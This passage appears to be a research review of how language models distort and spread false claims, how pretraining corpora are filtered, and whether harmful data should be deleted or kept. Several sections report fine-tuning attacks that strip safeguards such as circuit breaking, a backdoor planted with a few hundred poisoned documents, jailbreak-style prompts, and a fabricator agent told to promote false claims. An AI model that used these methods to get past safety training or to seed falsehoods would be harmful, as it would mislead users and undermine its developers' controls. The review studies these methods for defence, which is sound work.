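Researchers can run the telephone game with language models by giving each model the previous one's text and the same instruction. The models' weights do not change, so these experiments measure how models alter text, not what they learn from it.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had a model retell stories from earlier experiments with people, with each retelling based on the one before. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that these chains showed biases similar to those of humans, favoring gender stereotypes, negative events, threats and social information. It also cites a study by Chuang and colleagues in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information. A model may therefore prefer frightening stories, as people do, but treat false ones differently.

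Perez and colleagues then ran chains of 50 steps with several models, starting from 20 texts by people. The models had to rephrase a text, continue it or use it as inspiration for a new one. The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and described each attractor with a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value

If the slope s is close to 0, the attractor is strong, and texts end up with nearly the same value wherever they started. If s is close to 1, the differences between the starting texts remain. For example, if the intercept I were 0.02 and s were 0.1, a text with a toxicity of 0.9 would end at 0.11 and one with a toxicity of 0.1 would end at 0.03.

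Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom. Texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so checking a single output can miss a bias that builds up. Further training could also move an attractor or change its strength, which suggests that the next model may have different attractors.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, examined which details survive when a model repeatedly passes on a text. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They then passed the article through 100 steps of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces (34 percent) survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20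 steps, and asking the model at the end to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing.

Names and other basic parts of the story survived best. Quotations, the sources of claims, and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. In the original article, a councilman who had voted against the plan warned that the budget was likely to increase. A reader of a later version might learn that the city was renovating its libraries but not that anyone had doubts about the cost.

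Acceptance can hardly explain this pattern. Nothing suggests that the model treated the councilman's warning as less believable than the city's name, and it had no reason to reject either. It kept the details it treated as important. The experiment used one invented article and one model, so the exact proportion may not apply to other texts, but other chains in the same study lost similar kinds of content. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence, and strong emotions faded, especially negative moral ones. This loss of negative emotion differs from the preference for negative content in the 2023 experiments, perhaps because the models and instructions differed.

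Readers rated the texts after 100 steps as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts less well. Passing a claim between models could therefore make readers more likely to accept it, even though it has lost the evidence and doubts that would help them judge it.

### False claims in a network of agents

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the acceptance and spread of false claims in the same models. They wrote 540 false claims about invented things, each stating that something belonged to a category. They first asked each model about each claim on its own, then placed six copies of a model in a network. They instructed one copy, the fabricator, to promote the claim and gave the other five, which they called honest agents, no such instructions.

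The agents interacted for ten rounds. In each round, they searched a simulated web, read messages from their neighbors, stated whether they accepted the claim, and updated a private memory. Any honest agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which other agents could find in the next round. The researchers tried three patterns of connection between agents, and the last column of the table averages the results across all three.

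| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted by honest agents after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |

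Models accepted between 0 and 9.1 percent of claims when they answered alone. After interaction, they accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 percent, depending on the model and the pattern of connections. A model's initial acceptance rate poorly predicted its rate after interaction. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the most claims alone but fewer than most other models after interaction, while Qwen3-32B accepted none alone and the most after interaction. The rank correlation between the two rates across the ten models is roughly −0.4, but ten models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative.

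The models' first answers were more useful for predicting which claims would succeed. Yu and colleagues sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility, the lowest being impossible, and averaged the results for the four Qwen models. Asked alone, these models accepted 2.4 percent of the most plausible claims, then 1.3, 0.4 and 0.0 percent at the lower levels. After interaction, the order was the same, at 97.8, 96.0, 83.9 and 82.4 percent. Plausibility also helps a claim stick in training. So a model's initial acceptance may help predict which claims similar models will accept most often, even if it is no guide to which models are easiest to mislead. But the effect of plausibility was modest, since the models still accepted more than four-fifths of the impossible claims after interaction.

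Persuasion between agents may explain less of the large rise in acceptance than the word "network" suggests. The claims were about invented things that no ordinary page on the simulated web mentioned, so an agent that searched for a claim was likely to find the fabricator's article, much as a chatbot finds propaganda when it searches for a subject that only propagandists have written about. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when all the honest agents accepted a claim in the first round, the shared articles may have been the main reason. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents could not publish anything.

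The design leaves little room for agents to differ in how much they pass claims on or come into contact with them. Agents always stated their views to their neighbors, and those that accepted a claim automatically published it where everyone could find it. Because a person who believes a rumor may never mention it, the results are more relevant to automated agents that publish whatever they conclude than to human social networks.

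Removing the fabricator after a claim had spread made little difference. In a test with two of the smaller models, the researchers removed the fabricator halfway through but left its articles online. Average acceptance at each level of plausibility changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. Corrections worked better. In a test with one kind of network, acceptance was 84.4 percent without any defence, 79.7 percent when the researchers told agents from the beginning to think independently, 57.1 percent when they added articles refuting the claim, and 27.8 percent when they sent a correction to every honest agent.

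### Models as predictors of human belief

If models reacted to claims as people do, researchers could use them to forecast which false claims people will believe and share. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving language models a profile of each participant in their three surveys, including age, attitudes, media habits and social circle. They then asked the models to answer the survey questions as that person would.

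The models' answers moderately matched those of the real participants, but belief and sharing were more closely linked in the simulated answers. The rank correlation between belief and sharing was 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulation, compared with 0.34 to 0.61 among people. Anyone who relied on the simulation would therefore overestimate how well belief predicts sharing.

The simulated people were also too predictable. Their profiles explained 58 to 87 percent of the variation in their answers, compared with 4 to 23 percent for real people. The models relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and almost ignored personal networks, even though these helped predict what real people believed and shared. Choi and colleagues found that training text often links misinformation with those attitudes, so the models may be repeating what people write about who believes false claims.

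Some of the difference may arise because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models before calculating these figures. Averaging removes random variation, which remained in the real participants' answers, and tends to strengthen correlations. It is less likely to explain why the models ignored personal networks.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, compared models with a different human audience, the scientists who review, publish and cite new research. They measured the perplexity of more than 2 million paper abstracts (how hard each was for a model to predict), using models trained before the papers appeared.

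In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Abstracts of retracted papers had higher perplexity than those of ordinary research articles (an average of 12.1 compared with 9.2 for Llama-3-8B), but so did those of papers on lists of the year's breakthroughs. High perplexity therefore seems to predict that experts will disagree about a paper, but not whether they will eventually accept it. In the arts and humanities, the papers with the lowest perplexity were the most successful.

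Citations are closer to a measure of spread. Among papers in the most prestigious journals, those with higher perplexity received fewer citations at first, but the correlation was weak (about −0.12 or slightly stronger, depending on the model). Perplexity measures how predictable a paper's wording is, not whether a model would accept its claims. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only slightly, which suggests they reflect more than style, but an unusual topic could raise perplexity even if the conclusion were easy to believe.

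### Measuring uptake and spread together

None of these studies measured both how strongly a model takes up a set of claims in training and how far the same claims spread among people. Yu and colleagues came closest to comparing acceptance with spread, but they studied only models, and the models' weights did not change.

Comparing the claims a model learns with the claims that spread among people would be misleading, because widespread claims also appear in more documents. A model could learn them better for that reason alone, even if it were no more prone to accept them than obscure ones. Researchers would need to remove this advantage, for example by training a model from scratch on invented claims that each appeared in the same number of documents. They could then give the same claims to groups of people and record who believed each one, who passed it on and how many others heard it.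 They would have to tell participants that some claims might be false, which could make them more cautious than usual.

Real rumours would avoid that problem, but a model may already have read about them. Researchers could instead start with a model trained only on text from before the rumours appeared, then train it on equal numbers of documents about each rumour. They could then compare how readily it accepted each one with records of how far each had spread. If uptake predicted spread, that would be much better evidence for the link than any correlation in an ordinary corpus.

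### Model-written text in later corpora

The link between uptake and spread may grow stronger as models write more of the text that later models learn from. A model that takes up a claim can repeat it to many users, who may post its answers online, and agents can publish pages directly. When developers train new models on this text, the models form a chain much like the one in iterated learning.

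Perez and colleagues cite several experiments in which each generation of models trained on the previous generation's output. In some of them, later models produced mainly the most likely outputs, and rarer ones disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers could avoid this collapse by keeping the original human text and adding model-written text to it.

A model's decoding method can determine whether a false claim becomes more common. If 70 percent of human documents on a question give the same false answer, a model that uses greedy decoding will always give that answer. If half of the next corpus is human text and half comes from such a model, the false share rises to 85 percent. With random sampling, the share stays at 70 percent. If only 30 percent of the human documents were false, greedy decoding would reduce the share to 15 percent. Training on greedy output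 therefore makes the majority answer more common, whether or not it is true.

Real assistants avoid many famous myths, so their text may make later training corpora more accurate on those subjects. The risk of spreading false claims is greater when the claims are new or obscure. If models tend to leave out sources and expressions of doubt, as Gemini did in the telephone game, a tentative report could enter the next corpus as an established fact. If automated agents publish every false claim they accept, a corpus could contain hundreds of articles supporting a claim that no person has ever believed.

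## How a training corpus is filtered

Before training, developers throw away nearly all of the web text they collect. Most of it is junk, such as shopping menus, lists of keywords and copies of other pages. A smaller part is pornography, abuse or personal data. Even a well-documented pipeline such as Olmo 3's has no general check for truth, so a false claim on a well-written page has a good chance of reaching the model.

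### One page's route into the corpus

Suppose a health website publishes a clear 900-word article claiming that garlic cures flu, and 20 other sites copy it. A program first extracts the article's text from the web page's code and tries to leave out menus and advertisements. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that models did better when trained on text from a careful extraction program than on the plain-text copies that Common Crawl supplies, which contain too many menus. FineWeb is their public corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

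The article then has to pass a series of filters. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion pages archived between 2013 and 2024 and published counts for most steps. The shares below are approximate because those counts differ slightly.

| Step | What it removes | Share of starting pages removed | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Pages with banned words in the web address | 0.9% | 99.1% |
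| Length rules | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| Symbol rules | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Repetition rules | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 12.5% | 24.1% |
| Line rules | Pages that are nearly empty without lines such as "items in cart" | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| Language classifier | Pages not in English | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with many suspicious sentences | 3.7% | 15.2% |
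| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Near-duplicates | Almost identical copies | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Quality and topic selection | Low-scoring pages and surplus topics | 2.6% | 1.2% |

About one page in 80 reaches the final corpus, although many of the discarded pages were repeated captures of the same page. The steps up to the sentence rules cost only about $11,300 in rented computing for the whole pool.

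The share of pages that a filtering step removes depends partly on when the step runs, because a page that would fail several tests is counted only under the first one it fails. The language classifier removed only 2.4 percent of pages here. FineWeb checks language earlier, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 60 percent of documents failed that check.

The garlic article would pass all the rules, since it has an ordinary length, normal sentences and a harmless web address. Developers tune these rules to improve benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues compared better and worse web text on more than 50 statistics, turned those statistics into 16 candidate rules, and trained small models to test each rule. They kept the three that helped most. One removes pages where 12 percent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and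 raised the average score by about one percent.

Removing duplicates would reduce the 21 copies of the article to one. The near-duplicate step breaks pages into short runs of tokens and finds pairs that share about 80 percent of them, so a version of the garlic story that a site had retold in its own words would stay in the corpus. After this step, the number of times a claim appears depends more on how many people wrote their own account of it than on how often people copied it.

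Removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 of their web snapshots together, they lost up to 90 percent of the oldest pages. The pages that remained were worse than those removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages presumably stay online and appear in many snapshots, while much junk appears in only one.

Finally, the Olmo team gave every remaining page a quality score and discarded the lowest-scoring 40 percent within each topic. If the garlic article scored in the top 5 percent for health, the team may have repeated it up to seven times.

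### Toxicity, topics and personal data

A blocklist of web addresses misses abuse on ordinary websites, so some developers also score the text itself. Penedo and colleagues note that Dolma, an earlier open corpus, used both rules and a classifier to remove toxic text. For Olmo 3's web pages, Ettinger and colleagues instead describe a blocklist and a classifier that sorts pages into 24 topics, including adult content.

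The team used the topics to set the proportions of the corpus. In a test on 20,000 pages, 89.4 percent of the pages that this classifier labelled as adult content were adult content, but it found only 57.5 percent of all the adult pages. Deleting pages by this label would therefore miss more than two-fifths of the adult pages, and about a tenth of the deleted pages would be something else.

Personal data is difficult to filter because the same details, such as a person's name and employer, can be harmless in a conference paper but private in a bank statement. The Olmo team therefore used one language model to look for personal information in PDFs and another to identify the type of document. They then removed those of a type not meant for the public, which made up 4.9 percent of the PDFs. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept the pages but anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses,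 the numbers that identify devices on the internet.

### What a quality classifier learns

To train a quality classifier, developers collect examples of good text and of ordinary or bad text. The classifier learns which features distinguish them and then gives each new page a probability of belonging to the good set. The classifiers in *DataComp-LM* (2024) learned from 200,000 good texts and 200,000 random web pages. Some of the good texts came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Ettinger and colleagues used the same forum along with three collections that contain answers written by chatbots.

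Nobody has to check the classifier's training examples for accuracy, so a clear but mistaken Reddit answer can serve as an example of good text and a correct page from the random sample as an example of bad text. The classifier may also rely on layout. In one set of articles, 90 percent had the heading "See Also" or "References", so the DataComp-LM team removed these headings to make the classifier use the articles' main content.

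*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained this way gave many well-written, informative texts a 0 percent probability of being good. The classifier may have learned to rate news articles, and other text that doesn't answer a question, as low quality. If so, a careful news report about flu could score below the garlic article.

Penedo and colleagues used a more explicit standard for FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of their corpus. They had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favor very technical pages. They then trained a program to imitate these scores using much less computation, and kept pages it scored 3 or higher. The program's choices of which pages to keep had an F1 score of 82 percent, which measures agreement with Llama rather than with experts or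 the facts.

Models trained on FineWeb scored 33 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent. On ARC, a set of science questions, the scores were 46 and 57 percent. Filtering for educational text therefore seems to help a model learn facts that appear in exams. The scores are weaker evidence that filtering keeps out falsehoods that exams don't cover, since a page can present a common myth as fact in the same tone as a textbook.

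The educational filter also changes which people and attitudes the corpus represents. The model trained on FineWeb predicted text from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extreme content, better than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The filter had therefore probably removed much text of that kind, although it wasn't designed to. But educational text has its own slant, and in FineWeb-Edu "man" tended to appear with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

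Classifiers can disagree widely about which pages are good. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared two public classifiers with its own on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65 percent of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 52 percent and Reflection's 91 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Reflection chose the pages and decided which were good, so the test favors its classifier. But models also needed about a quarter less computing power to reach the same loss on general web text when their training data was filtered with Reflection's classifier instead of DataComp-LM's.

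### The threshold and its errors

A classifier produces a score, and developers have to choose the score at which they remove a page. Suppose that 0.5 percent of a million pages are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest gives

harmful pages removed = 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750

harmless pages removed = 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950

harmful pages left = 5,000 − 4,750 = 250

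The classifier labels about 99 percent of pages correctly, but about two-thirds of the pages it removes are harmless because there are 199 harmless pages for every harmful one. The table adds invented error rates for a more lenient and a stricter threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
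| Middle | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 250 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 4,950 | 49,750 | 50 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle threshold removes about 11 harmless pages for every extra harmful one, and moving from the middle to the strict threshold removes 199. The harmless pages removed may also be mostly about a few subjects, such as medicine or sex education, if pages on those subjects use similar vocabulary to the harmful pages.

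The number of harmful pages that a filter misses grows with the corpus. The Olmo pool had 9.7 billion pages after deduplication. If 0.5 percent of them were harmful, filtering at the middle threshold would leave about 2.4 million harmful pages and remove nearly 97 million harmless ones. Whether such a small share of harmful pages affects the model depends on what they contain. A general tone of contempt in those pages might have little effect, but a few hundred documents were enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

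A detector can do much better when the fault is mechanical. Reflection built one to find scanned pages where the text-recognition model had got stuck repeating itself. It caught 92 percent of these pages and wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of clean ones. In a million pages of which 0.5 percent were faulty, it would remove 4,600 bad pages and about 600 good ones. Endless repetition, unlike abuse or dangerous advice, is easy to define and measure.

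The threshold may depend on how much text a developer needs. *The Pile* (2021) lists nine settings for its quality filter, which kept between 6 and 59 percent of pages. The team chose one that kept 24 percent to get a corpus of the right size. Penedo and colleagues kept 1.3 trillion tokens by requiring an educational score of at least 3, whereas a minimum of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

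### Why falsehood is harder to filter than toxicity

A reader can usually recognise an insult from its words, although irony and quotation cause mistakes. The words of a claim often give no sign of whether it is true. If one text says a bridge opened in 1932 and another says 1923, the reader has to consult another source to find out which is right. The classifier for the Pile relied on single words and pairs of words, which are enough to recognise a style but give almost no indication of whether a date is correct.

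A truth filter would also need examples reliably labelled as true or false. Experts disagree about how much salt is safe to eat, for example, so anyone labelling claims about it would have to take a side. People disagree about toxicity too, but a developer can settle that by adopting a policy on what to remove, which wouldn't settle a factual question like the one about salt.

Text that was correct when written can also become outdated, such as a 2014 page that calls Barack Obama the president of the United States. When two pages are nearly identical, the Olmo pipeline keeps the more recently archived one, which may help if a website has updated an article. This step does not remove old pages that are worded differently from newer ones, and deleting every outdated page would remove much of the record of the past.

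Corrections cause a further problem because they repeat the claim they correct. Suppose 700 pages endorse a myth and 300 debunk it. A filter that selects pages by subject alone and removes 90 percent of them leaves 70 endorsements and 30 corrections, so 70 percent of the remaining pages still endorse the myth. A filter lowers that share only if it distinguishes endorsements from corrections and removes a larger proportion of the endorsements. For example, removing 90 percent of the endorsements and 60 percent of the corrections would leave 70 and 120, reducing the share to 37 percent.

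A capable language model could read each page and judge its claims, much as Llama 3 judged educational value. It would probably do well on famous myths, which today's assistants already resist. It would be least reliable on new or obscure claims, where its training gave it little evidence, and these are the claims a propagandist has the best chance of planting. It would also miss any error it shared with the web, and that error would pass into the next model. A single page may contain dozens of claims, so the developer would have to decide whether one mistake is enough to remove the page.

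### Filtering by accuracy or by source

Program code is the main exception, because software can check some of it, while no comparable program can check ordinary prose. The Olmo team filtered Python code for a later stage of training by removing files with syntax errors and using a linter, a program that detects likely mistakes. Training on this code improved the model's programming scores, but the team also used a language model to rewrite the files, so the filter's own contribution is unclear.

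For ordinary text, developers have mostly used rough signs of a source's reliability. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a vote score of at least 3. For GPT-3, it filtered web pages with a classifier trained on that corpus, Wikipedia and books. Another corpus, CC-100, contains text that a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict well. A page can pass the last two tests by sounding like an encyclopedia. A Reddit vote is at least a human judgement, but people also vote for links that are funny or that confirm what they believe.

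Gopher's more heavily filtered corpus may have helped it on TruthfulQA, but the model differed from earlier ones in other ways, so the results are hard to interpret.

Developers could also weight sources by how trustworthy they are. In the earlier example of 800 forum posts and 200 reference pages, 640 of the posts and 60 of the pages give the false answer. If a developer repeats each reference page k times, the false share becomes

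(640 + 60k) / (800 + 200k)

This is 70 percent when k is 1, 59 percent when k is 3 and 48 percent when k is 7. So the developer would need more than six copies of each reference page to make the true answer the more common one, and would first have to identify those pages.

The Olmo team set the proportions of its sources mainly by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. The resulting corpus repeats its mathematical web pages about four and a half times on average, but includes only about two-thirds of the available text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A developer who weighted sources mainly by factual reliability would presumably have used more of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text.

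### What developers disclose

Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often treated their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". They pointed out that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download, came with very little information about their training text. Disclosure since then has been uneven and tends to include more detail about filtering for quality than about filtering for harm.

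Several smaller projects have published their basic filtering rules. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes how pages for an Indian model were sorted into low, medium and high quality, with only the last group kept. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) says that, for an Arabic model, people labelled pages as high or low quality according to their clarity and overall quality. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives the minimum quality score for its web documents, 0.8, and names the software that filtered out harmful and adult text. But the Salamandra project did not keep the original raw data, so outsiders can't easily check what the filters removed.

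Reflection's report on Beam is much more detailed. Removing near-duplicates cut Beam's English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. Rules on form then reduced it to 14.9 trillion, and the quality classifier reduced it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection also reports that a widely used set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text that Reflection chose to keep. This suggests that rules designed for ordinary prose can discard a lot of good material.

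The same report covers the safety filtering of the corpus in one paragraph. Reflection removed sexual content and some kinds of personal data, but the paragraph doesn't state how much it removed or the filters' error rates. The company does publish error rates for its detectors of blank and repetitive pages. It plans to add filters for individual harms.

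## Removing harmful text or keeping it and teaching from it

Once developers identify harmful text, they can delete it from the training data or keep it and use it to teach the model. Deleting it should make it harder for the model to learn what it contains. But a model trained on almost no abuse may be bad at recognizing it, which could make later safety training less effective. Recent experiments support deleting dangerous technical knowledge and keeping some toxic language, and a few methods try to combine the benefits of both approaches. Hardly any of this work concerns false claims.

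### Deleting dangerous knowledge

The main argument for deletion is that safety training after pretraining is easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that existing safeguards consistently break within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change the weights and the developer can't recall the copies. If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

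To test this, the researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's corpus unfiltered and tried to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon from the others. They had a language model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The stricter filter deleted every document containing two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and deleted only 4.96 percent of all documents in that stage. Both filters erred on the side of deleting too much, so they also removed a lot of harmless science.

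O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover topics close to weapons research but fairly harmless in themselves, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, when guessing should give 25. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to score each answer separately, without seeing the others.

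The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores on non-biology tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

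The difference between the two methods was much larger when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted this much better than those with circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

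Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get, and note that the documents and tests they used, together with similar material on other dangers, cost over $200,000 to create. But an attacker wouldn't need the tests, and nobody knows how much text a real attack would require.

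Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

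How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. Someone who can give the model a page of instructions could also read the page, so the model may add little. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the weakness could be useful, because the developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

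When a document contains one dangerous passage, filtering by document means either losing the harmless text or keeping the passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. This could matter because models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

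Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in context, so that "virus" counted as medical in an article about flu but not in one about computer security. The researchers tried two treatments. Masking let the model read the medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaced each of these tokens with a placeholder, so the model couldn't read them.

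To compare methods at different sizes, they calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the largest model trained with tokens removed, using less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, at least within the range of sizes tested.

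The figure of 7,000 can make the effect seem larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise the loss by only about 56 percent. The exam results are easier to interpret. The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

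The filtered models were also bad at answering ordinary health questions. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of at least 10, according to another language model that graded the answers. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such poor answers would be a success if the subject were dangerous, but they are a drawback when people have good reasons to ask about it.

Rathi and Radford then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with unlearning, in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest model size, the attack needed 13 times as many tokens against token removal as against unlearning, 3 times as many against masking, and 1.5 times as many against document filtering. Hiding the medical tokens completely therefore protected much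 better than masking, which let the model see the tokens but did not train it to predict them.

One objection to filtering is that a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused other questions. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

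They suggest that a model can refuse successfully by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, without understanding the subject. This would be enough to ban a whole subject, but not to apply finer rules. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

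### Keeping toxic text

Toxicity is a different problem, because almost any ordinary corpus contains the words a model needs to insult someone. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering also lowered scores on most kinds of question answering.

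Longpre and colleagues studied models mainly as they came out of pretraining. Li and colleagues asked whether toxic text could be worth keeping once post-training is taken into account. They began with the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has room for, so some of them have to share. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, written as a vector v of length 1, the entanglement of concept i is its largest overlap with any other concept:

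entanglement of i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

With an entanglement of 0, a developer could change one concept without affecting the others. At 0.8, pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units along the direction for some other concept, perhaps a harmless one. Li and colleagues found that, in a tiny artificial model, a concept was highly entangled when it was rare in the training text and grew less entangled as it became more common.

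They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total text. Linear probes recognised toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the 25 percent model than from that of the clean model. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the model became especially good at detecting toxicity, and these are the parts a developer would want to adjust.

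The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10 percent 4chan text in its training data, which was the easiest to correct. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, 10% 4chan |
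|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred responses | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but less toxic after each treatment. Strong steering gave the most striking result, but it also damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more. Weak steering is better evidence because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one (16.3 compared with 19.8), with much less damage to predictions (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88).

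Among more common methods, training on preferred responses worked much better on the 4chan model than on the clean one, but fine-tuning on good examples worked only slightly better. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using text designed to make the models comply. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 percent against the clean one, a difference of 15 requests.

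The benefit lasts only while the steering is on. Someone who downloads the weights and turns it off gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. When the share of toxic text rose above 10 percent, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The best share probably depends on the model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

### Reading risky text without learning to write it

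In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to recognise a kind of text and to produce it at the same time, because it is trained to predict every token. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by changing the loss. Suppose a page contains an insult followed by "the moderator deleted the comment". The method does not reward the model for predicting the insult, but still trains it to predict what the moderator did. To do that well, the model has to recognise that the earlier words were abusive.

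For a safe token to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −log p as usual. For a risky token, Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives:

masked loss = 0

penalty = −log(1 − p)

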